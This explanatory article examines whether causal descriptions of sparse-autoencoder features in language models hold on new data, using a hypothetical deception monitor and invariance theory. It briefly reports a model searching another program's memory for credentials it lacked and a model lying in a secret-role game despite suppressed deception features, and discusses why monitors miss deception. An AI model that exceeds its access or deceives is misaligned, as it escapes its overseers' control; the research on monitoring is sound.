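# Whether causal explanations of neural network features hold on new data

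## Feature explanations and how data can change

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what these activations represent. Researchers look for features, which are directions, subspaces or learned units in the space of activations that they interpret as representing something, such as a city or a lie. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature only as a subspace and leaves it to experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything.

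Single neurons make poor features because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites the activations as a combination of many learned features, nearly all of them at zero. Its encoder computes the feature values as a = σ(Ex + b), where x is the list of activations, E and b are learned, and σ sets values below a threshold to zero. Its decoder then reconstructs x as x̂ = Da + d, where each column of D is one feature's direction. A standard form of training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most feature values to zero. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs including one with about 131,000 features for a single layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, of which a few dozen are active at a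 time. That is too many features for people to describe by hand, so language models write the descriptions.

Suppose a language model labeled one of these features "deception" after reading a few dozen short excerpts on which the feature was active. The excerpts might include a con man in a novel, a news story about fraud, and a spy rehearsing a cover story. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) lists several features with similar labels from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including "Acts of deception and dishonesty" and "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". Now suppose a developer wants an alarm that goes off when its model deceives a user, and connects the alarm to the "deception" feature.

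That alarm is a monitor, which reads activations while a model is in use and flags dangerous or dishonest behaviour. The other common way to build a monitor is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations, in this case "deceptive" or "honest". Training a probe requires labelled examples, whereas a developer who uses an existing feature trusts its description instead.

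In 2026, Anthropic built something close to this for use during training and described it in the system card (the safety report released with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company chose SAE features for a list of concepts that included deception, recorded each feature's highest activation on each transcript, and flagged the transcripts where that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. It then had to discard some of the flagged transcripts because the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character mentioned it.

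### Describing a feature from the text that activates it

An activation-based description states what a feature represents, inferred from the inputs that activate it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the automatic method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), using GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only that explanation, it predicted the neuron's activation at each token of other text. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, while the great majority scored poorly.

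To label the deception feature with the version that Paulo and colleagues use, researchers first run 10 million tokens of text through the model and record where the feature is active. They take 32-token excerpts around 40 of those places, mark the active tokens, and ask Llama 3.1 70B for a concise description of what the excerpts have in common. The result might be "language about deception or concealment". In a second prompt, they give this description, without the original excerpts, alongside new passages, only some of which activate the feature, and ask which ones do. The label is scored by how accurate these guesses are. Writing labels for a million features this way costs about $200.

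A feature's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues got "the concept of a buffer" from the most strongly activating examples. When they sampled from the whole range of activations, the label also included "buff" and the television character Buffy. A deception label based on the strongest examples could likewise describe the most dramatic lies and miss text that activates the feature only moderately.

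The procedure has changed little since then. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes essentially the same steps as typical, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the accuracy of such predictions to measure how interpretable an SAE is. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a careful recent example, gives the explainer up to 30 excerpts per feature: the ten with the strongest activation and five from each quartile of activation strength. Two language models write descriptions and grade each other's. They grade on up to 50 active and 50 inactive passages from articles not used for the explanation, along with a harder set of inactive passages on which a similar feature is active.

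In these tests, held-out text means other passages from the same kind of source. A label can do well on them and still fail on other kinds of text. OpenAI, which invented the method, warned about this in the announcement that shares the 2023 paper's title. It said that even high-scoring explanations "could do very poorly on out-of-distribution texts" because they describe a correlation and not the mechanism that produces it.

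### Describing a feature by changing it

An intervention is a deliberate edit to the activations. Steering adds a feature's direction to them, ablation removes the feature, and patching copies in a value from another input. An intervention-based description is a statement of what a feature does, inferred from how such an edit affects the output.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) call their version TokenChange in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They run 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each through the model, once normally and once with the feature held at a high value. For every token in the vocabulary, they average the change in its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. An explainer model then writes the description from the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most. If holding the deception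 feature high raised the logits of "pretend", "fake" and "disguise", the label would still fit, but if it raised those of "detective" and "alibi", "crime fiction" might be a better label.

To check a description of this kind, the same team steers the feature and two randomly chosen others, then asks a judge model which of the three sets of generated text fits the description. Paulo and colleagues instead measure how much more probability a scorer model assigns to the description after reading steered text than after reading ordinary text. The score is the average of log p(z | steered text) minus the average of log p(z | ordinary text), where z is the description. They compare features at a fixed strength of intervention, because steering almost any feature strongly enough makes the output repetitive and therefore easy to describe.

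These descriptions also rest on a sample, often a smaller one. In Paulo and colleagues' intervention experiments, the explainer receives ten prompts per feature, drawn from the same corpus as the rest of the data. Steering produces a different kind of evidence from reading excerpts, but it does not necessarily cover more kinds of text.

Two experiments on Llama 3.3 70B show how much the effect of steering features can depend on the setting. In the study of self-referential processing, the model scored 0.44 on a test of truthfulness when the researchers suppressed deception-related features and 0.20 when they amplified them. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put the same model into a game where it holds a secret role and wins by lying about it. They turned deception-labelled features all the way down and then up, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection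 methods", and the model kept lying. Turning down features about bananas did keep bananas out of the conversation, as expected. Someone who had seen only the first result would have had reason to think that the deception-related features control dishonesty. However, the two teams used different tasks and steering strengths, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call their results preliminary, so the comparison cannot settle why the outcomes differ.

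### What turns a feature on, and what it does

A description can concern either of two links:

content of the input → activation of the feature → output of the model

The first link covers what turns the feature on, and the second covers what the feature does once it is on. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) introduced a separate test for each. The observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept in its label, and the intervention test checks whether the neuron causally affects how the model handles that concept.

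What activates a feature and how the feature affects the output can need different descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition and pushes the output towards war. The two descriptions make sense together because the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", but either alone would mislead. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes "input features", which mainly reflect the input, from "output features", which mainly affect the output. One of its input features is active on the word "primary". Steering with it did nothing useful at low or medium strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

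A monitor mainly uses the first link, in reverse. It infers deception when the deception feature is active, so its usefulness depends on P(deception | a), the probability of deception given the feature's activation a. A steering experiment estimates a different quantity, P(output | do(a := v)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the activation to a value v, overriding the text that would normally determine it. The experiment can therefore succeed without giving any information about which inputs activate the feature in ordinary use.

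Anthropic's system card contains an example in which a feature's activations and its causal effects suggest different explanations. In one episode, Claude Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched for them in another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory. Judging by activations alone, the feature seems a reasonable warning sign. Yet when the researchers amplified it, the searching dropped sharply, because the model flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Turning the feature down also reduced the searching, but because the model never considered the idea and went about the task by ordinary means. A description based on amplification would have been something like "promotes refusal", and a developer who relied on it might have left the feature out of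 the monitor.

A monitor meant to warn of a lie before the model tells it also needs the second link to hold, because an active feature that no longer affects the answer doesn't help predict it. Researchers can test the first link causally too, by editing the text and measuring the feature's activation. But Paulo, Gur-Arieh and their colleagues base their causal descriptions on edits to the activation itself, which don't test the first link.

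### Three ways the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a description or monitor and the data it is applied to. Data of the same kind as the fitting set is in-distribution, and data of a different kind is out-of-distribution. People use "shift" for at least three different things, some of which threaten the deception monitor more than others.

The mildest change is in proportions, where the same kinds of input appear more or less often. Paulo and colleagues encountered this incidentally. In their sample of one text collection, RedPajama-v2, about 30% of the features in the Gemma SAE were active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with 15% on another collection, the Pile. For a monitor, new proportions can make most alarms false even if the detector's error rates stay the same. If a deception monitor catches 90% of deceptive transcripts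 and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, 99% of its alarms are correct on a test set that is half deceptive, but only about 8% are correct in use if one transcript in a thousand is deceptive. The AUC-ROC, a common measure of detectors, would be the same in both cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores above a randomly chosen honest one, which does not depend on how many there are of each.

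New data can also include kinds of input that the fitting data never contained. If a feature was labelled using excerpts from novels and news, for example, nobody has checked whether it responds to the log of a software agent quietly altering a configuration file. DeLeeuw and colleagues report a possible case of this. They examined labelled features from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, while the model lied in their game. The features "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples, and only one for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The shift from ordinary text to a game transcript may explain this, but the researchers also raise the possibility that the labels were wrong from the start.

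In the remaining case, the inputs look familiar but the relationship between a cue and the label changes. *Feature salience* (2026) describes an image classifier that relies on a photographer's watermark. The watermark helps as long as it appears with the right label, but accuracy should fall once the photographer redesigns it. Such a cue is a spurious correlation, which helps prediction in the fitting data but disappears or reverses elsewhere. For the deception feature, the cue might be talk of secrets and cover stories. Novelists put such talk near lies so that readers know a character is lying, but a model that deceives a user has no reason to narrate the deception. If the transcripts full of secrets come from people writing thrillers with the model's help, the monitor would flag those transcripts and miss the model's actual lies.

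Real shifts mix these cases. In the arithmetic above, new proportions alone were enough to change what an alarm meant.

### The claim that causal evidence is more robust

Many researchers expect intervention-based descriptions to remain accurate more often under such changes. The standard wording of this expectation comes from a paper by Paulo and colleagues, first circulated in 2024, which gives two reasons why one might describe features by their effects. One reason is that the effects can be simpler to describe. They found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but whose activating inputs have no simple description. To explain a feature like that, an explainer only needs to notice the pattern in the output, without retracing the computation that led to it.

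The other reason is causal evidence. They write that anyone who wants to steer a model needs to know what a feature causes, and that prior work "has argued that causal evidence is more robust to distribution shifts". They cite two theory papers for this claim, Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues' *On causal and anticausal learning* (2012) and Peter Bühlmann's *Invariance, causality and robustness* (2018). Both predate the automatic labelling of language-model features.

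The wording is cautious because the paper is reporting an argument that others have made, and does not test it. The prompts used to write the intervention-based descriptions came from the same pool of text as those used to score them. Paulo and colleagues compared two text collections only for activation-based labels, and the scores barely differed between collections. Their sentence also does not make clear which link is supposed to be robust. Steering gives evidence about a feature's effects, which could stay the same on new data even if the inputs that activate the feature changed completely. The deception monitor would then fail even though the claim was true.

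Researchers disagree about whether causal explanations of features hold on new data. Some think they do, because a mechanism keeps working the same way when the data around it change. Others think patterns observed in sufficiently varied data predict what happens on new inputs just as well, without any need for interventions. Joshi and colleagues defend a third position, that an intervention supports conclusions only under the conditions tested, and that anyone extending the result has to state which parts of the new setting differ from the old one and which stay the same.

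## The case that causal descriptions carry over to new data

Researchers who expect causal descriptions to hold on new data start from the idea that mechanisms are stable. Rain, for example, raises a river in much the same way whether it falls often or seldom, so a rule for how far the water rises per millimetre of rain can be used in both dry and wet valleys. A rule based on something that merely accompanies high water may fail in the next valley. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who recognised in 1943 that an outcome keeps the same relation to its causes when circumstances change. Paulo and colleagues cite this paper and one other for the claim that causal evidence is more robust. The paper concerns prediction in general, and applying it to the features of a language model requires a further inference.

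### Two ways to predict a river

Let X1 be the rainfall in a valley, Y the level of its river, and X2 the reading on a gauge in the water, each as a deviation from its average. Suppose that

- X1 has variance s²
- Y = X1 + noise
- X2 = Y + noise

where the two noises are independent of each other and of X1, and each has variance 1. The value of s² depends on the environment, meaning one setting with its own distribution of data. In a valley with steady weather s² = 1, and in a stormy one s² = 9. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use three variables linked in the same order as their opening example.

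A forecaster who regresses the river level on rainfall gets a slope of 1 in both valleys. Regressing it on the gauge reading gives a slope of (s² + 1)/(s² + 2), which is 0.67 in the steady valley and 0.91 in the stormy one. The gauge works the same way in both valleys, but the river level varies less in the steady one, so a high reading there is more likely to be noise and the best estimate gives it less weight. The relation between gauge and river is therefore not invariant (the same in every environment).

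With both predictors, the best rule is half the rainfall plus half the gauge reading. Its average squared error is 0.5 in both valleys, compared with 1 for rainfall alone, so a forecaster who has seen only these two valleys has good reason to use the gauge. Suppose the gauge in a third valley is wired backwards, so that X2 = −Y + noise. The two-predictor rule's error rises to s² + 2.5, or 3.5 when s² = 1, while the rainfall rule's error stays at 1.

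The table gives the average squared error of each rule when the forecaster fits it in the steady valley and then uses it elsewhere.

| Rule | Steady valley | Stormy valley | Steady valley, gauge reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall only: X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gauge only: 0.67·X2 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 6 |
| Both: 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The causal rule predicts worst of the three in the valley where the forecaster fitted them, and it has an advantage only after certain changes. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) explains that the two-predictor rule still works in the stormy valley because, if only the distribution of the causes changes, the outcome keeps the same relation to its causes and effects taken together. Rainfall alone predicts better than the combination only when something interferes with the gauge.

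### Predicting effects and predicting causes

Predicting the river from rainfall goes from cause to effect, while predicting it from the gauge goes from effect to cause. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues call these causal and anticausal prediction in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), the other paper behind the robustness claim. They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect, P(effect | cause), contains no information about how the cause is distributed, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. In their example, the basic machinery that splices genetic transcripts may be the same across species even though the genomes differ, so a causal model of splicing might work on a new species.

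If the input X is the cause and its distribution changes, the assumption implies that P(Y | X) stays as it was. If X is the effect, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

and the right-hand side contains P(Y). A change in how common the outcomes are will change the prediction even though the mechanism, P(X | Y), is intact. Anticausal prediction is the ordinary situation in much of machine learning. Someone's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, so a program that reads handwriting infers a cause from its effect.

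A monitor that uses a feature to detect what a text contains also infers a cause from its effect, because the text causes the activation. This is why most of the earlier monitor's alarms were false when deception was rare, even though its error rates stayed the same. For such cases, Schölkopf and colleagues recommend first modelling how the cause produces the effect, then applying Bayes' rule with the new proportions. A developer who knows the monitor's error rates and can estimate how common deception is could use this method to correct the monitor, if new deceptive transcripts activate the feature as often as the old ones did. A monitor that predicts when the model is about to lie is different, because the activation comes before the output and may help cause it, a link that steering tests.

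Schölkopf and colleagues test one consequence of their assumption, though they prove no theorems. The test concerns semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set. The extra inputs provide more information about P(X). If X is the cause, P(X) is uninformative about P(Y | X), so the extra inputs should not help. In anticausal problems, where X is the effect, they might. The team sorted data sets from published studies into causal and anticausal ones and looked up the results. Among 26 classification data sets, unlabelled inputs produced no significant improvement on the three causal ones but helped on several of the anticausal or confounded ones. In regression, they reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.016) and made little difference on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results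 in natural language processing.

The pattern supports the independence assumption, though the researchers sorted the data sets by their own judgement and had few causal ones. It does not measure how well any predictor works after the data shift. The researchers also warn that, even in the causal direction, a rule learned from finite data may fit well only where the old inputs were common, even if P(Y | X) is exactly the same in the new setting. A forecaster who has seen only light rain might fit a straight line that fails in a flood, although the physics of the river has not changed.

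### Invariant causal prediction

Schölkopf and colleagues assume that we already know which variable is the cause. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, instead try to find the causes. If causes give invariant predictions, then data from several environments can help to identify which variables are causes.

Their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that some set S* of the predictors has the same relation to Y everywhere. In the linear version there is a list of coefficients γ*, non-zero only for the predictors in S*, such that in every environment e

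Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ* + εᵉ

where μ is a constant and the noise εᵉ is independent of the predictors in S* and has the same distribution in every environment. The predictors themselves may be distributed in any way at all. In the non-linear version, the distribution of Y given the predictors in S* is the same in every environment. The direct causes of Y form such a set if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, and if no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The complete set matters here, since a relation with only some of the causes may vary.

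The procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, test at significance level α whether S is invariant. One way is to fit a single regression to all the data and check whether its errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the predictors that appear in all of the kept subsets.

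In symbols, the result Ŝ is the intersection of all subsets S that pass. With plenty of data from the steady and stormy valleys, the four possible subsets fare as follows:

| Subset | Comparison of the two valleys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No predictors | Variance of Y is 2 in one and 10 in the other | Rejected |
| X1 | Slope 1 and error 1 in both | Kept |
| X2 | Slope 0.67 in one and 0.91 in the other | Rejected |
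| X1 and X2 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5 and error 0.5 in both | Kept |

Rainfall (X1) is the only predictor in both kept subsets, so the method returns X1. It gets the right answer without any data from the valley with the reversed gauge.

The method comes with a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, everything it returns belongs to S*:

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

The proof uses the fact that S* is one of the subsets tested. Because S* is invariant, a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If the test doesn't reject S*, then S* is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains nothing outside S*. The guarantee depends only on the test of S*, so it needs no correction for the number of subsets tested.

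The guarantee rules out false discoveries, but the method can still miss true causes. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set passes and the method returns no predictors. The same is likely to happen with two valleys where s² is 1 and 1.05 and the forecaster has a few hundred measurements from each, because the river levels will look equally variable in both. It would happen even if the only second environment were the valley with the reversed gauge, because that change, though drastic, doesn't affect how the river behaves. The method can identify rain as a cause only if the rain differs between environments.

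Peters and colleagues derive some conditions under which the method finds every cause in a linear model with normally distributed noise. One sufficient condition is that, for each predictor, some environment intervenes on that predictor alone and fixes it at a value other than its usual average. Two environments also suffice if the second randomly rescales or shifts the noise of all the predictors at once. If an environment acts on Y directly, usually no subset of predictors passes, and the method again returns nothing.

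Across 100 simulated set-ups, invariant causal prediction kept its rate of false selections within the 5% target, while every rival method's rate reached 40% or more in some set-ups. However, it was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in 23 set-ups, and a competitor was best in 54.

A test on yeast addressed new data more directly. The data covered the activity of 6,170 genes in two environments: 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The researchers held back some of the deletions and tried to predict which other genes each would strongly affect. Bühlmann reports that the method found eight significant effects in the whole genome, six of which were real. Its five top-ranked candidates were all correct. The only other method that did better than random guessing also relied on invariance. Because these predictions concerned interventions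 absent from the training data, they are better evidence for the causal position than the semi-supervised results, though the method found very few effects.

Applying the same procedure to a language model's features would take an enormous amount of computation. The number of subsets doubles with each added predictor, and the SAE that Paulo and colleagues studied, with about 131,000 features, has more than eight billion pairs of features alone. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues picked ten candidates for each gene and then tried subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets. According to *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025), existing general methods still rely on some form of exhaustive search.

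Interpretability researchers need such a search less than geneticists do, because they can set a feature to any value and observe the effect. For them, the useful part of the theory is the original implication that causal relationships are invariant, and the conditions it requires.

### The best rule for the worst case

Bühlmann states the benefit of causal predictors as a result about worst cases. Let F be the set of all environments in which the forecaster might have to predict, including those that nobody has observed. For a linear rule with coefficients b, consider the largest average squared error that it makes anywhere in F:

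max over e in F of E[(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)²]

The causal coefficients minimize this maximum if F contains every environment produced by a change that neither acts directly on Y nor alters how the predictors produce Y.

The valleys show why. If a rule gives the gauge any weight, its error is enormous in some environment in F where a broken gauge reads a million. If a rule gives rainfall a weight other than 1, some valley in F has storms heavy enough to make the rule's error arbitrarily large. Only the rule with weight 1 on rainfall and 0 on the gauge avoids this, because its error is 1 in every environment.

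This result concerns protection against arbitrarily large changes, not average performance. If the gauge is reversed in a fraction p of valleys with s² = 1, the two-predictor rule has an average error of 0.5 + 3p, which is below 1 when p is less than one in six. A forecaster who cares about average error and thinks reversed gauges are rarer than that should use the gauge. Someone responsible for flood warnings might still prefer the causal rule. Safety monitoring seems more like flood warning, since a few missed deceptions could matter more than many correct calls, but that is a judgement about how much harm different errors do and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

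Bühlmann's own paper goes on to a method for people who expect changes of limited size. Anchor regression splits a rule's error into a part that varies with the environment and a part that doesn't, and minimises

(error unrelated to the environment) + γ · (error related to the environment)

With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. Larger values penalise a rule more heavily for errors that vary with the environment. Bühlmann reports a theorem that, in a linear model, this sum equals the worst-case error over shifts up to a size set by γ. The best rule for moderate shifts can therefore lie between ordinary regression and the rule that protects against unlimited shifts, because a measurement whose relationship to the outcome changes slightly between environments can still improve predictions. So one of the two papers cited for the robustness of causal evidence also shows that purely causal prediction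 can be more cautious than necessary.

The two conditions on F exclude many changes that happen in practice. A dam that releases water upstream acts on the river directly, and dredging changes how rain affects the river level. After either change, nothing guarantees that the old rainfall rule still holds. Hidden common causes also lead to errors. If warm fronts bring rain and also melt snow, a regression on rainfall wrongly attributes the effect of the meltwater to the rain, and the size of the error depends on how much snow there is. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, proves a limit on this error for one idealised type of common cause, and asks readers not to cite the idea without its strong assumptions. An experimenter who could turn the rain on and off at random would avoid the error, because the rain would then be unrelated to the snow. Steering and patching have the same advantage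 inside a network.

### Learning what is invariant

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful variables, but an image comes as pixels, and no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for such data in 2019. IRM learns a representation Φ of the input, rather than choosing among given variables, such that the same classifier on top of Φ is optimal in every training environment. If cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% from another, the best use of a green background differs between the two, so the learner should drop the background from Φ. Solving this problem exactly is hard, so they also proposed a practical version that adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss whenever a small rescaling of the predictor would lower that loss in some environment.

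Some follow-up work showed that invariant risk minimization (IRM) often fails to achieve its goal. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features keep a fixed relation to the label and others, the unstable features, do not. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than unstable features. With fewer environments, it relies on unstable features, and a predictor that uses only those features can even have a lower training loss than the correct one. In the non-linear case, a predictor can score almost perfectly on IRM's objective and still get almost every prediction wrong when the unstable correlations reverse.

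In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show that the simplified form of invariant risk minimization (IRM) on which the practical version is based can do worse than ordinary training, even with unlimited data. Their example has only two binary inputs and simplifies a test from the original IRM paper, in which the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label during training but misleads afterwards. The digit's shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test time. The exact form of IRM ignores colour and has a test loss of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the simplified form.

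*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposed a different objective in reply. On one coloured-digit problem, its test loss was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRM, 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an ideal reference predictor. On another, it improved only slightly on IRM, from 0.69 to 0.64. These are small synthetic problems, and a better objective does not supply the varied environments that Rosenfeld and colleagues showed IRM needs in the linear case. If a model's activations contain hundreds of directions whose relation to deception is unstable, IRM could need hundreds of differing data sets to learn a stable monitor from those activations.

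The failures are evidence against attempts to discover stable relations from observation alone, but not against the claim that a known cause continues to have its effect when it acts through an unchanged mechanism. Supporters of intervention-based descriptions need that claim, and the mechanism in a neural network is unusually easy to specify precisely.

### A network's weights stay fixed

Once training ends, a language model's weights normally stay the same. Joshi and colleagues write the activations at layer l as a function of those one layer below,

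a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

with the same function f⁽ˡ⁾ for every input. Chaining the layers above l together gives a single function g from the activations at layer l to the output:

output = g(a⁽ˡ⁾)

Here a⁽ˡ⁾ must include the numbers for every token in the text so far, because later layers combine information from different tokens. The output can be the model's probabilities for the next token, which are the same whenever the activation is the same, even if the model then picks a token at random according to them.

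The function g meets both of Bühlmann's conditions. A new kind of text affects the output only through the activation, and it cannot change the mechanism, because processing text does not change the weights. A developer can check that the weights file is still the same. The guarantee no longer holds once someone retrains or fine-tunes the model.

Fixed weights are a firmer basis for expecting causal descriptions to carry over than the assumption Schölkopf and colleagues make, that a mechanism is independent of the distribution of its inputs. Part of that assumption fails here, because training fits the weights to a body of text and they therefore contain information about how that text is distributed. But robustness requires only that the mechanism stay the same when the inputs change, and fixed weights ensure that it does.

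An experiment that sets every activation at a layer has exactly the same result on in-distribution and out-of-distribution text. Suppose a researcher records every activation at layer 20 while the model reads a spy story, then patches them into the same layer while the model reads a tax form of the same length. From that layer on, the model computes what it would have computed for the spy story, and this holds for any second text of that length.

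Observation works as well as patching at this level. The whole activation determines the output probabilities, so P(output | a) and P(output | do(a)) are equal. Recorded pairs of activations and outputs therefore give facts about g that are as permanent as those from patching. The path from text to activation is also a fixed function, so the same text always produces the same activation. An activation-based description goes wrong on new data because the texts are different; the network still responds to each text in the same way.

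Fixed weights also don't ensure that anyone has described g correctly. The warning about finite data applies here because a layer's activation consists of thousands of numbers per token, and Paulo and colleagues' explainer writes an intervention-based description from ten prompts. The network may respond quite differently to activations unlike any that those prompts produced.

A supporter can still reasonably argue that causal descriptions of single features carry over to new data. A steering experiment samples the behaviour of g, which is the same on all text, while a label based on excerpts also depends on which texts were in the corpus. If a feature's contribution to the output is fairly separate from the rest of the activation, a description of that contribution should carry over to new prompts. Fixed weights alone do not guarantee this, because the rest of the activation can differ between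 prompts, so only experiments can show whether it does.

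## The case that observed patterns predict as well

A forecaster can predict whether a river will flood tonight by reading the gauge, without knowing what makes rivers rise. Some machine learning researchers likewise treat prediction on new data as a goal of its own, which correlations can meet without a causal account. They can accept the mathematics of invariance and still doubt that shifts in practice often reverse a correlation, as wiring the gauge backwards would. If most shifts are milder than that, a forecaster who discards every predictor that isn't a cause loses accuracy and gains little in return.

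### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the causal claim on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks are to predict something about a person, such as whether they have diabetes, earn a high income or voted. Nastl and Hardt divided each data set into domains, trained models on some of them and tested the models on another. For example, they tested the income models on New England after training them on the rest of the United States. They tested the unemployment models on people without a high school diploma.

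Nobody knows the true causes in such data, so the researchers sorted the features by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is very unlikely to affect it. A wider "arguably causal" set added features whose influence is plausible or runs both ways. Of the 25 features in the diabetes data, they classed four as causal: sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change weight and eating habits. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as "anti-causal" because diabetes makes them more likely.

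The main experiments covered about 42,000 models, from boosted decision trees to purpose-built causal methods. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate, within error bars, both in the familiar domains and in the new one. Models that used the arguably causal set of features also outperformed those that used only the causal set in all 16 tasks. In seven tasks, the models that used only the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer.

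Causal features didn't make up for their lower accuracy with a smaller drop in the new domain. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly more with causal features than with all features. It dropped less with causal features in one task, hospital mortality, and only because the models using them kept predicting the majority outcome.

Anti-causal features, which are effects of the outcome, were also useful. Five tasks had them, and in all five, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain. On their own, they predicted about as well as a constant guess in the training domains, and in two tasks they did very badly in the new domain. If only causes were allowed as features, the deception monitor would have no inputs, because activations are effects of the text.

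Methods designed to find stable relations did not help. In the eight tasks with enough training domains to run them, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and similar methods never outperformed ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified any causes in only one of six tasks.

Nastl and Hardt suggest one reason why using all available features might work. If each domain contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best classifier for one domain is also the best for the others, so a model should get as close to it as the features allow. This argument works when the proportions depend only on the features. If the outcome becomes rarer among cases with the same features, as deception may in real use, the best classifier can change.

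### Missing causes and mild shifts

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, defend causal theory by arguing that the features labelled causal don't behave like causes. They re-examined three of the data sets where the causal features had done worst by comparison, and looked at how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains. Many of the features whose relation changed most were labelled causal, including race and place of birth in the income data, and the relation hardly changed for many features without the label. A complete set of causes should have a stable relation to the outcome, so either some labels are wrong or the data leave out something that influences both the features and the outcome.

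Nastl and Hardt checked whether their results could be due to features wrongly labeled as causal or non-causal. They dropped each causal feature in turn, added each leftover feature to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Using all the features remained at least as good everywhere except in data from an online learning tool, where models predicted better in new schools without the feature that records which skill a problem tests. That feature is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't support relying on causal features. However, these checks mostly cover single labeling mistakes. The hospital-mortality data have 7,491 features, so 500 random subsets cover very few of the possible combinations, and no subset can include a cause that nobody recorded.

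Missing causes may explain why the extra features helped. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) study hidden causes whose distribution varies between environments. Melting snow was one such cause in the river example. A forecaster who can't measure the meltwater should still consult a thermometer, which doesn't raise the river but carries information about the missing cause. Reddy and colleagues prove that in such cases a good predictor has to learn relations specific to each environment, and that invariant relations alone are not enough.

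In one comparison from Reddy and colleagues, boosted trees scored 69.9% on new domains with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. A neural network scored 73.8% with the arguably causal features and 73.3% with all features. Most of the improvement in these figures therefore came from relaxing a very strict definition of "causal", and little came from adding features that are not even arguably causal.

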